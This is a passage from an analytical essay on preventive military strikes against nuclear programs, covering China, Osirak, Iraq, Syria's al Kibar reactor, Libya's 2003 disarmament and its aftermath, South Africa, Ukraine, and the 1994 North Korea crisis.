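The American role is also in dispute. According to papers from the National Security Archive, a State Department official, John Holdridge, told a Soviet diplomat that full-scale war could "extend into other areas of the world." Farley's *1969 Sino-Soviet War* reports that the Chinese writer Liu Chenshan claims Washington threatened to attack the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons if it struck China. No known American document confirms this. The journalist Patrick Tyler, by contrast, has argued that President Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet strike.

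China's nuclear arsenal may have prevented an attack in 1969, but the country still faced threats, and its leaders fled the capital. In the years before China's first test, when it was easier to attack, American officials kept most of their planning for a strike secret.

### How the three views fare

Fear of retaliation can explain both decisions not to strike China only if it includes fear of conventional war as well as nuclear attack. Fear of nuclear retaliation alone can't explain the 1964 decision, because China had no bomb then. Even with conventional war included, the explanation also depends on how little a strike was expected to achieve. Leaders might have accepted the risk of retaliation if a strike had promised to end the Chinese program for good.

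The threat view better explains why Washington planned a strike than why it dropped the plan. China was a hostile autocracy that had fought the United States, so it met all the conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps associate with attacks and serious plans for them. But the State Department and the Pentagon reached opposite conclusions about how dangerous a Chinese bomb would be. Explaining decisions by perceived threat therefore requires knowing whose perception counts, and in 1964 that depended partly on who was president.

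The alliance view seems to fit this case poorly, since the United States wanted almost nothing from Beijing in 1964, though what it wanted from other countries did matter. Rusk would not give up the NATO missile force in return for Soviet help against China, and Robert Johnson feared that an unprovoked attack would damage American standing abroad. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a State Department intelligence analyst, wrote in an October 1963 paper that a "modest" Chinese force able to threaten the Soviet Union but not the United States might serve American interests. Burr sees the thinking behind Nixon's later opening to China in this paper, but there is little evidence that it influenced the decision in 1964.

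## Iraq and Syria: strikes on programs without a deterrent

The United States and the Soviet Union held back from attacking China's nuclear plants. Nuclear sites in Iraq and Syria were attacked, though neither country ever had a nuclear weapon. These cases show how enforcers treat states whose nuclear programs have not yet produced a deterrent, and how long an attack delays such a program.

### The raid on Osirak

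France agreed in 1975 to supply a research reactor called Osirak (or Osiraq) for Iraq's nuclear site at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Iraq had wanted a different model that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, but France did not supply it, according to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, still publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

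Israel first tried to stop the project by lobbying France and leaking warnings to the press, and in April 1979 its agents bombed the reactor core in a French warehouse. The Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, by the former State Department official Bennett Ramberg, counts the killing of three scientists as part of the same campaign. Prime Minister Menachem Begin put an air strike to his security cabinet in October 1980. Some officials, including the deputy prime minister and the head of military intelligence, doubted that Iraq could build a bomb and expected a raid to cause serious political damage. Begin overrode them. He wanted to attack before the reactor started up, because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material.

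On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes. Fields, in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, reports that the strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was nine months into a war with Iran and did not retaliate. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in response and sought help from Iraq and the Soviet Union, but Fuhrmann notes that both showed little interest.

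The diplomatic consequences for Israel were also mild. The Security Council condemned the raid and called on Israel to put its nuclear facilities under safeguards, in a compromise text that Iraq had negotiated directly with Washington. The United States temporarily withheld a few F-16s, but it also warned that it might reconsider its role in the IAEA if the other members suspended Israel. Having a powerful ally reduced the consequences Israel faced for attacking a safeguarded reactor, so alliances can affect who gets to act as an enforcer as well as who becomes a target.

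### What the reactor could have made

Israel said the reactor would soon be making plutonium for bombs. Reiter collects several estimates of how much it could have made. For each estimate, the last column of the table shows how long the reactor would have taken to make 5 kg, about the least that a sophisticated bomb requires.

| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
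| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi program | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

These figures estimate what the reactor could produce and don't account for how much Iraq could have taken undetected. A CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), said that a uranium blanket around the core might raise output to 10 kg a year, but that Iraq would find it very hard to install one without the IAEA or the French detecting it.

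French technicians were due to work at the site until 1989, and inspectors would have come as often as every two weeks. According to Reiter, diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used so much extra fuel that France would have noticed and could have stopped deliveries. Sceptics of inspection pointed out that Iraq had shut inspectors out for a few months in 1980, claiming that Iranian bombing had made the site unsafe. But some French technicians stayed throughout, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

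Osirak was therefore a poor source of bomb material while France and the inspectors were there. It may have been more useful for training. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes in International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Iraq meant to learn from the reactor in case it later acquired a better one that nobody inspected.

### A larger program in secret

Three months after the raid, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, the leading Iraqi nuclear physicist he had imprisoned, and set him to work on a bomb. According to the Iraqi scientists' memoirs that Reiter uses, Saddam asked Jafar why Israel could have nuclear weapons when Iraq could not, and said Iraq needed something to deter Israeli aggression. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the NPT. Inspectors could then keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq enriched uranium elsewhere.

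Reiter reports that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. The figures come from Jafar and from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist whom other Iraqis and former UN inspectors have accused of exaggerating or worse. The later totals have some independent support. The inspector David Kay told US senators in October 1991 that the program had involved about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that its value was first estimated at about $5 billion and later at twice that. The starting figures are less certain, and Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* describes only a tenfold increase in staff and money. The raid can't account for all of the growth, because the war with Iran also gave Saddam a reason to want a bomb.

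In 2004 the analyst Jeremy Tamsett defended the raid by pointing out that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. He argued that losing Osirak had forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which was harder to make. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq did design a secret replacement reactor, but let the project lapse in 1988 because enrichment had priority for resources. Reiter replies that Tamsett's figure for Osirak's plutonium output, 25 kg a year, is about three times even the Israeli estimate. By 1991 Iraq had also failed to solve basic weapon design problems that would have delayed a plutonium bomb too, such as how to make the explosive lenses that compress a bomb's core.

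In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) uses Iraqi sources that became available after 2003. She accepts the part of Tamsett's case that says the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but concludes that it also triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before. She calls the earlier effort "both directionless and disorganized" in a passage quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*.

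Reiter thinks that in December 1979, before the raid, Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb. The evidence for this order is weak because it comes from Hamza's memoir, but Ramberg notes that Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons. Saddam probably already wanted nuclear weapons, and the raid gave him a reason to organize and fund the work out of the inspectors' sight.

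American analysts partly anticipated this. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote in August 1981 that the raid had set the program back temporarily but might have increased Iraq's interest in weapons, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). In 1983, when Jafar had been back at work for almost two years, the CIA called the raid a significant setback and still saw no identifiable weapons program. It thought Iraq would need a large foreign reactor to make bomb material and did not expect Iraq's secret attempts to buy such material to succeed.

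### What the bombing of 1991 missed

The United States and its allies went to war in January 1991 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, not to stop its nuclear program. Iraq had by then begun a crash effort to build one bomb from reactor fuel that was under safeguards. Some UN inspectors later thought it might have succeeded by the middle of 1991, but Reiter considers this too early because Iraq had not yet built the centrifuges it needed or finished the design. It had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000 more, and the former inspector David Albright estimates that it could have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995.

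American aircraft damaged Tuwaitha and other known sites but missed much of the hidden program, which inspectors found after the ceasefire. Part of it used electromagnets to separate uranium, a method the United States had abandoned soon after the Second World War and had long ago described in declassified documents. Ramberg concludes that bombing slowed the program and that only inspectors with the authority to destroy equipment could end it. They had that authority because Iraq had lost a war and was under heavy sanctions, so force contributed more by getting inspectors into the country than by hitting nuclear targets.

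Later strikes had fewer nuclear targets. On 17 January 1993 the US Navy fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections. Fuhrmann credits the strike with significantly curtailing what was left of the electromagnetic enrichment program. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in Operation Desert Fox, with the stated aim of degrading its weapons of mass destruction. Only one target, a plant containing machine tools that could help make centrifuges, seems to have had any connection to nuclear work. The UN's weapons inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them back for nearly four years.

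### The invasion of 2003

Without inspectors in Iraq, American officials had to judge the country largely by its past. According to exportcontrols.info, the CIA had testified in 1993 that Iraq probably still had more than 7,000 nuclear scientists and technicians and could make enough material for a bomb within five to seven years if sanctions and inspections ended. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the intelligence agencies, said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The agencies did not expect Iraq to have a bomb before 2007 unless it got the material from abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear program.

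Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. The invasion began less than two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to find the weapons, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear program and destroyed its hidden chemical stockpile in 1991.

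The invasion supports the retaliation view, since the attackers knew that Iraq had no nuclear weapon. But they believed it could retaliate in other ways. In the 2002 estimate, intelligence agencies judged that Saddam would probably use chemical or biological weapons once he had irretrievably lost control, though they had little confidence that they could predict when. The belief seems to have been sincere, since the Pentagon vaccinated hundreds of thousands of troops against anthrax and smallpox, and soldiers crossed the border in protective suits.

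The 1991 war is in some ways a better test, because Iraq actually had chemical weapons then and had used them against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. The United States attacked anyway, after warning Saddam of severe consequences if he used them. The chance of retaliation (r in the attack rule) may have looked high in both wars. But the expected loss (L) was far smaller than for a nuclear strike, since troops had protective equipment and the United States could threaten a much worse response. Both decisions therefore fit the retaliation view only if that view is limited to nuclear retaliation.

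Iraq's supposed arsenal was also the main public reason for the 2003 war. It raised both B, the value of attacking, and the attacker's expected losses, so it may have made Iraq less safe. According to the Survey Group, Saddam had maintained some doubt about his weapons, partly to deter Iran. Waltz expected doubt about a small state's nuclear arsenal to deter attackers, but doubt about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons did not protect it.

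The threat view can also explain why Iraq was targeted, because it was a hostile autocracy that had fought the United States. But Iraq's actual capability had almost vanished by the time of the invasion, the largest of the attacks, so any threat explanation of the invasion has to rest on what officials believed.

In 1983 the CIA saw no nuclear weapons program in Iraq, although scientists were working on one. That mistake made the opposite one more likely in 2002, when most American intelligence agencies saw a program that no longer existed. Inspectors had also visited Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s without finding the secret enrichment work, and officials who remembered this had some reason to distrust a clean inspection report in 2003.

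The inspectors were right about Iraq's nuclear program in March 2003, and more time would have let them check further. No rule required the United States to wait for them or accept their findings. A government that has disarmed can't protect itself by opening its sites if the enforcer treats a failure to find weapons as a sign that they are well hidden.

### Al Kibar

In 2007 Israel learned that Syria was building an undeclared reactor with North Korean help at al Kibar, in the eastern desert. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. In a memoir passage quoted by Fuhrmann, Bush wrote that he thought the mission would be easy but expected "severe blowback" if the United States attacked without warning or a public justification. The memoir also says that American intelligence was confident the building was a reactor but not that Syria had a weapons program. Bush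 said he would not justify an attack unless intelligence agencies found that it did, a stricter standard of proof than he had applied to Iraq.

Israel destroyed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before it could operate, and did not publicly admit the raid until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid responding, which lowered r. Syria then had a large chemical arsenal and missiles that could reach Israel, so this is another case in which chemical weapons did not prevent an attack. Few foreign leaders condemned the raid.

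Syria bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. They found traces of processed uranium there in 2008, and in 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. Nobody has shown that Syria tried to rebuild it. Ramberg takes the case as evidence that bombing can end a program if the target lacks the expertise to start again, though the civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding difficult anyway.

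### How much time bombing buys

Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011), in *Attacking the Atom*, examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 to see whether they delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. Peacetime strikes caused modest delays. Raids during a war already under way were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important targets were, as in Iraq in 1991.

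The peacetime result rests on very few cases, chiefly Osirak and al Kibar. For Osirak, it also depends on a guess about what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked the reactor. The evidence on inspections makes it unlikely that Iraq could have diverted plutonium with French technicians present, but if it could have, the strike caused a substantial delay.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that the strikes that delayed a program came well before any nuclear threat was imminent. International law gives an attacker the least support at that stage, so they expected such strikes to draw the most condemnation. The strike on Osirak fits that expectation, but the one on al Kibar does not. This suggests that C, the direct cost of attacking, depends on who the target's friends are and how publicly the attacker acts, as well as on the law.

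Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief hypothesizes that the result of an attack depends on how developed the country's nuclear program is. A country with very little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive, while one that has mastered every step of making nuclear fuel can recover quickly and may decide that it now needs a bomb. In between, an attack could have either effect. Syria fits the first description. Iraq is harder to place, because the CIA thought its program was still rudimentary just before the Osirak raid, yet Iraq responded with a much larger effort. It had oil money, trained scientists and a ruler who took the attack as proof that he needed a deterrent.

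An enforcer should subtract from B the risk that a strike provokes a more determined effort to build a weapon. The political scientist Scott Silverstone calls this problem the preventive war paradox, in which a militarily successful attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run, and uses Osirak as one of his cases. Israel avoided the worst of that outcome because Saddam invaded Kuwait. Ramberg thinks Iraq might otherwise have had a nuclear weapon by the mid-1990s.

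## Libya: whether giving up a weapons program invites overthrow

Iraq and Syria lost nuclear sites to air attack, but Libya gave up its program by agreement in December 2003. Less than eight years later, Western aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi. Officials in North Korea and Iran have cited Libya ever since as proof that a ruler who disarms will lose power. If they are right, the retaliation view applies even to governments that only hoped to have a bomb.

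### What Libya had in 2003

Gaddafi took power in 1969 and began seeking nuclear weapons the next year. Libya tried to buy a bomb from China, Pakistan and India, but all three refused. It joined the NPT in 1975 because the Soviet Union made that a condition of supplying a research reactor. *They Will Laugh at Us*, a scholarly chapter on American and British pressure on Libya, describes how the program's purpose changed. At first Gaddafi wanted prestige and a counterweight to Israel. After American aircraft bombed Libya in 1986 in response to terrorism, he wanted protection from the United States. In 1990 he said that nobody would think of attacking Libya if it had missiles that could reach New York.

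Starting in the mid-1990s, Libya bought most of its nuclear equipment from a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), the IAEA inspectors' final report, shows how far the purchases fell short of a bomb. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and an enrichment plant links many of them in a cascade.

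| Part of the program | What Libya had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate and about 2 tonnes of the gas that centrifuges enrich | Any enriched uranium |
| Basic centrifuges | 20 assembled machines and parts for 200 more | A complete cascade |
| Advanced centrifuges | Two machines, and parts from an order for 10,000 | Rotating parts for the machines on order |
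| Weapon design | Documents from Khan's network | The ability to design or make the components |

Inspectors found no sign that anyone in Libya had worked on an actual weapon. They could not reconstruct the whole program, because Libya had run much of it in secret for two decades and kept few records.

### The secret talks

Libya had tried to trade away the program before the UN imposed sanctions on the country in 1992, but the United States showed little interest. Libyan agents had bombed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, killing 270 people, and the US government wanted Gaddafi gone. In 1998 the United States and Britain separated the Lockerbie dispute from the weapons dispute. UN sanctions would stop if Libya handed over two Lockerbie suspects, while American sanctions would stay until it gave up its weapons programs. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, and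 secret talks began the next month.

In early 2003 Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam approached British intelligence about the weapons. Negotiations started in March, just before the invasion of Iraq. The CIA and Britain's MI6 ran them in such secrecy that even the US secretaries of state and defense were not supposed to know. The negotiators also kept out John Bolton, who favored overthrowing Gaddafi.

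Libyan officials at first denied having a nuclear weapons program. In October the two agencies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya and took the evidence to Tripoli without announcing the seizure. Saif al-Islam later said that this discretion had persuaded his father that the two governments were not looking for an excuse to attack. Libya let in a team of American and British experts that month, though its officials still told them Libya wanted only nuclear power. In November the agencies gave the Libyans a recording of Khan discussing the purchases with the head of the Libyan program. During a second visit in early December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted nuclear weapons.

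On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear program, destroy its chemical weapons and longer-range missiles, and admit inspectors. In March 2004 the IAEA's Board found Libya in non-compliance but reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended its cooperation, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2004). Libya had broken the same kind of promise as Iraq and Iran, but it had confessed and was handing over the equipment. By September everything it had bought from Khan's network had left the country.

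In return, Washington lifted most of its sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Libya also wanted a guarantee that the regime would survive but did not get one, as Braut-Hegghammer explains in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*. American negotiators had said that they did not seek regime change, and President George W. Bush publicly promised "an open path to better relations" to leaders who disarmed. Britain went further in a joint letter of June 2006, in which it and Libya promised not to use force against each other's territory or political independence.

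Braut-Hegghammer interviewed Libyan officials in 2005 and 2006, before the 2011 war, and found that many already regretted the deal. They felt cheated and humiliated, and the economic benefits had disappointed them.

### Why Gaddafi agreed

Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney credited the invasion of Iraq for Libya's decision to give up its weapons program. Cheney often pointed out that Libya announced the decision five days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein. But the Libyans had shown British and American experts the most secret parts of the program in the first half of December, before the capture. When Gaddafi saw the pictures of Saddam, he hesitated and suggested a delay. Prime Minister Tony Blair then spent half an hour on the telephone reassuring him.

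Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, accept that American willingness to use force influenced Gaddafi but think it was "probably not the most important" factor. They give more weight to sanctions, diplomacy and Libyan politics. Libya's oil industry relied on American technology, and the head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his staff were searching junkyards for parts. Officials who wanted foreign investment had won Gaddafi over in 1998. Jentleson and Whytock also think the deal depended on Washington's repeated assurances that it wanted to change Libya's policy, not its regime.

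*They Will Laugh at Us* explains Libya's decision to give up its weapons program mainly by reassurance. A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will spare it, so even a more frightening threat can fail if the target expects punishment either way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Gaddafi had more reason than ever to fear an American attack, yet in late 2001 or early 2002 Libya paid Khan at least $100 million for an enrichment plant. Libya agreed to give up the program two years later, after negotiators had worked hard to reassure it.

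The main weakness of this account is that its evidence for what Gaddafi thought comes largely from his son and Western negotiators, who all had reasons to stress good faith. Fear may also have influenced him gradually. Even so, Libya's offers in the 1990s are hard to reconcile with the claim that the Iraq war alone changed his mind.

### The war of 2011

Protests began in eastern Libya in February 2011 and turned into an armed uprising after security forces fired on the crowds. On 25 February the UN secretary-general said that more than 1,000 people had died, according to *Ten Myths About the 2011 Intervention in Libya* (2016). Gaddafi's army recovered and advanced on Benghazi, the rebels' main city. On 17 March, with Russia and China abstaining, the Security Council passed Resolution 1973, which authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians.

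Two days later an American-led coalition began destroying Libya's air defences and driving back its armoured columns. NATO then took over the campaign, which lasted seven months. In October its aircraft hit Gaddafi's convoy as he fled his last stronghold, and rebels caught and killed him.

The air campaign probably decided the outcome. The Strauss Center's *Did the Military Intervention in Libya Succeed?* reports an estimate by the political scientist Alan Kuperman that the civil war would have lasted about six weeks without the campaign. The rebels were in retreat by mid-March, so a war that short would most likely have ended in a victory for Gaddafi.

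Within days of the first strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said the 2003 deal had been "an invasion tactic to disarm the country" (PRI, 2011). A State Department spokesman replied that Libya's situation had "absolutely no connection" with its giving up nuclear weapons (Hwang, 2011, *U.S. dismisses N. Korea's claim Libya's nuke abandonment led to bombings*).

### The quarrel over the "Libya model"

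Before 2011, diplomats held Libya up as an example of the rewards for disarming. Cirincione and Prasad (2004), in *One Year Later in Libya*, praised the approach taken there as a way to end a weapons program "by changing regime behavior rather than by changing the regime." Ban Ki-moon, then South Korea's foreign minister, reportedly went to Libya to ask Gaddafi to win over North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, according to 38 North's *Libyan Lessons for North Korea* (2011).

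Bolton, by then national security adviser, revived the phrase in April 2018, as President Trump prepared to meet Kim's son and successor, Kim Jong Un. Bolton said the administration was "looking at the Libya model". *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning* (Davenport and Atlas, 2018) explains that he meant the sequence of 2003, when Libya gave up its program quickly and got its concessions afterwards. A North Korean vice foreign minister, Kim Kye Gwan, took him to mean the overthrow of 2011 and accused Washington of planning "the destiny of Libya or Iraq" for his country.

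Trump then made the same association. "In Libya, we decimated that country," he said, according to Newsday. He promised that Kim would stay in power under a deal and warned that North Korea could share Libya's fate without one. Four days later, Vice President Mike Pence said that matters would "only end like the Libya model ended" if Kim refused, according to Defense One (2018). When his interviewer said that some people saw this as a threat, Pence called it "more of a fact".

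Another North Korean vice minister called Pence a "political dummy", and on 24 May Trump cancelled the meeting. He revived it within days and met Kim in Singapore on 12 June. Trump and Pence had both given the Libya model a threatening interpretation, so the North Koreans hardly needed to invent one.

### Whether a bomb would have saved Gaddafi

The claim that Gaddafi fell because he disarmed depends on two guesses, that Libya would otherwise have had a usable nuclear weapon by 2011 and that the weapon would have kept NATO out.

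Saif al-Islam and the head of the nuclear program told Braut-Hegghammer that Libya had been five years from the nuclear threshold when it stopped, which would have meant a bomb in about 2008. She calls this clearly unrealistic. American intelligence analysts had expected Libya to be able to build a warhead by 2007 but later concluded that they had overestimated the program. Libya had spent three decades and hundreds of millions of dollars without enriching any uranium. The CIA had also penetrated Khan's network, so the rest of Libya's order might never have arrived. *They Will Laugh at Us* is more cautious, noting that some experts found the program more advanced than they had expected. But if Gaddafi had refused to disarm, by 2011 he would most likely have had an unfinished enrichment plant that other countries knew about and could bomb.

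If Libya had somehow built a bomb, it probably would have deterred the intervention. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, thinks that other states would have been "much more reluctant" to attack. The uprising did not endanger the intervening governments, and several of President Obama's senior advisers, including the vice president and the defense secretary, opposed joining in even against a Libya without nuclear weapons, so a little more risk would have been enough to change that decision. A ruler who expects to die if he loses also has little reason for restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations quoted an anonymous South Korean on a collapsing North Korea, whose leaders would surely threaten to use their weapons: "Even if they are bluffing, it's going to change the entire strategy."

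A bomb might also have led foreign governments to send troops to secure it before rebels or terrorists got hold of it. It would not have helped Gaddafi much against an uprising in his own cities.

Suppose, for illustration, that Libya had a 20% chance of getting a usable weapon by 2011, and that such a weapon had an 80% chance of keeping NATO out. Continuing the program would then have had only a 16% chance of preventing the intervention, and Gaddafi would have faced up to eight more years of American sanctions and a greater risk of a preventive strike. On these numbers, disarming was a reasonable choice, even though it ended badly. A government much closer to a bomb than Libya was would have a better chance of deterring an intervention and might reasonably keep its program.

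The evidence on motive is clearer. Memoirs and interviews used in *They Will Laugh at Us* indicate that Obama's senior advisers argued about the danger to Libyan civilians and hardly mentioned the 2003 deal. Only a few junior staff worried that an attack might convince countries like Iran that they needed nuclear weapons. Libya's disarmament was not the reason for the attack, and the State Department's reply to North Korea was accurate on that point. But the reply did not address critics such as Carpenter, who argues that staying non-nuclear "merely made a regime-change agenda easier and more certain." His argument is that nuclear weapons would have been an obstacle to war, which holds only to the extent that Libya could have built them.

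Libya did lose the benefit of a promise, since Britain joined the air campaign less than five years after signing the joint letter. A defender of the intervention can answer that the Security Council had authorized force and that no promise to Gaddafi entitled him to attack his own people. Another ruler considering disarmament would take no comfort from that answer, because he would most need the promise during an uprising. Saif al-Islam told Braut-Hegghammer that his father had worried in 2003 that Western powers might support a popular revolt once the program was gone.

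### South Africa and Ukraine

South Africa and Ukraine, unlike Libya, gave up actual weapons.

| State | What it gave up | What it received | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Six complete bombs of its own, dismantled by 1991 | No security guarantee | No foreign attack |
| Ukraine | About 1,900 long-range Soviet warheads and many shorter-range ones, all gone by 1996 | Security assurances, reactor fuel and money | Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded in full in 2022 |
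| Libya | Centrifuges, uranium and weapon designs, removed in 2004 | Sanctions relief and informal assurances | NATO's air campaign of 2011 |

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. When President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle them in 1989, Cuban troops were leaving Angola and Soviet influence in the region was fading. The white minority government lost power in the 1994 election, but it had negotiated that change with its domestic opponents. Some historians suspect that it also disarmed to keep the bombs out of the next government's hands. South Africa was not attacked after disarming, so disarmament does not by itself bring an attack, but the case is weak evidence about states whose enemies remain dangerous.

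In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek help from the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. None of them promised to defend it. Russia broke the agreement twice and could veto any response by the Council. The Stimson Center compares Ukraine's decision to disarm to Gaddafi's misplaced trust in Western governments.

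It is less certain that Ukraine gave up a working deterrent, because Moscow kept the codes needed to launch the long-range missiles. Ukraine had the warheads and a skilled missile industry, so it might have gained control of the missiles in time, but Russia and the United States were pressing it to give up the weapons. Keeping them could have brought isolation or a Russian attack while the country was newly independent and nearly bankrupt. Still, Ukraine had a far better chance than Libya of turning what it held into a usable arsenal, so its case more strongly supports the claim that a state loses protection by disarming.

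### What leaders believe

The lesson that governments draw from Libya can influence them even if it rests on a poor reading of history. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, contrasted Libya's surrender of its program with Iran's increased nuclear efforts, according to the Stimson Center. Common Dreams (2013) reported that Iranian hard-liners were citing Libya to argue against any concessions in nuclear talks. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, proposed a Libya-style agreement for Iran at the White House in 2025, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called it a dream that would "never come true", according to IranWire. Netanyahu wanted a deal in which "we go in, blow up the facilities, dismantle all the equipment", according to The New Arab's *Can the Libya model work for Iran's nuclear programme?*

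North Korea has been just as consistent in its statements. Its state news agency wrote in 2016 that Saddam and Gaddafi "could not escape the fate of destruction" after giving up their nuclear programs. After Kim Jong Un defended his arsenal again in March 2026, the South Korean scholar Yang Moo-jin said the fighting in Iran had reinforced this "long-standing argument", according to KSL's *Kim Jong Un says North Korea's nuclear status is irreversible, threatens South*.

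The belief that giving up a weapons program invites overthrow predates Gaddafi's fall. North Korea had already said, on an anniversary of the Iraq war, that disarming would open the way to an American invasion, as OODA Loop's *N. Korea* records. It tested its first bomb in 2006, when Gaddafi was still on better terms with the West.

The conduct of Iran and North Korea, which is better evidence of their beliefs than their speeches, suggests that Libya's fate has affected which deals they will accept more than whether they will negotiate. Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear program in 2015, two years after its hard-liners had invoked Gaddafi, but it kept its enrichment plants. In 2018 North Korea refused to disarm first and be rewarded later, and offered to move in stages. Kim Jong Un had hardened his terms by September 2025. He told parliament that he was willing to talk if Washington stopped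 demanding that he give up his weapons, and added that the world already knew what the United States did to countries after they disarmed, according to OPB's *North Korea’s Kim Jong Un ready to talk if U.S. drops denuclearization* (2025).

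## North Korea: how the military option closed

North Korea's leaders cite Libya to explain why they keep their nuclear weapons. But no country bombed North Korea in the years before it had them, although the United States prepared to in 1994. We can find out what protected it by examining how it could have retaliated each time American officials considered force.

### The inspections crisis

In the 1960s the Soviet Union and China both refused to help North Korea build a bomb. At the end of the 1970s the country's founder, Kim Il Sung, ordered a reactor at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, that needed almost nothing from abroad. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang, 2018) notes that most academic theories had predicted that a poor dictatorship facing the threat of attack would fail to build a bomb.

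North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but kept inspectors out until 1992. The inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted, and it refused them access to several suspected nuclear waste sites. The first Bush administration relied on diplomacy. It had announced the withdrawal of American tactical nuclear weapons from South Korea, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told South Korea and Japan not to consider military measures, according to Wampler (2017), in *Engaging North Korea*.

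In March 1993, as American and South Korean troops held an exercise, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. Defectors later said that Kim Jong Il, Kim Il Sung's son and the head of the armed forces, spent much of that month in a bunker issuing orders. He seems to have thought an attack was possible. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that summer, but by the end of the year American officials believed it might have enough plutonium for one bomb.

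The dispute became a military crisis in the spring of 1994. North Korea blocked inspectors from parts of its reprocessing plant and then began unloading the reactor's fuel, from which it could extract more plutonium. In June the head of the IAEA said the agency had permanently lost the ability to check whether North Korea had diverted material to weapons. The United States proposed a UN arms embargo and sent Patriot missile batteries to South Korea.

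### The plan to strike Yongbyon

The Pentagon planned to destroy the site with cruise missiles and F-117 stealth aircraft. William Perry, the defense secretary, believed the strike would not spread radiation (*Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war*, Los Angeles Times, 2017). His assistant secretary, Ashton Carter, told PBS that planners had studied each building, were "absolutely confident" in the strike, and expected it to set the program back by many years. In the attack rule p × B > C + r × L, the chance of success (p) was therefore high and the delay (B) was worth having.

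The argument against the strike was the risk of retaliation. North Korea had about a million soldiers near the border, thousands of guns trained on Seoul, and Scud missiles that could hit other parts of South Korea. The planners expected to win the war, but thought it would be fought in Seoul's crowded suburbs. In Harvard Magazine's *The Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003), a planner puts possible casualties in the hundreds of thousands. According to Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea* (2002), Perry and Carter prepared both to strike the reactor and to mobilize hundreds of thousands of American troops.

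South Korea's defence minister, Rhee Byong Tae, told Perry in April 1994 that in another war "the country will be totally wiped out." In the record of their meeting, which the National Security Archive published, Perry also assures Rhee that the United States would not start a war.

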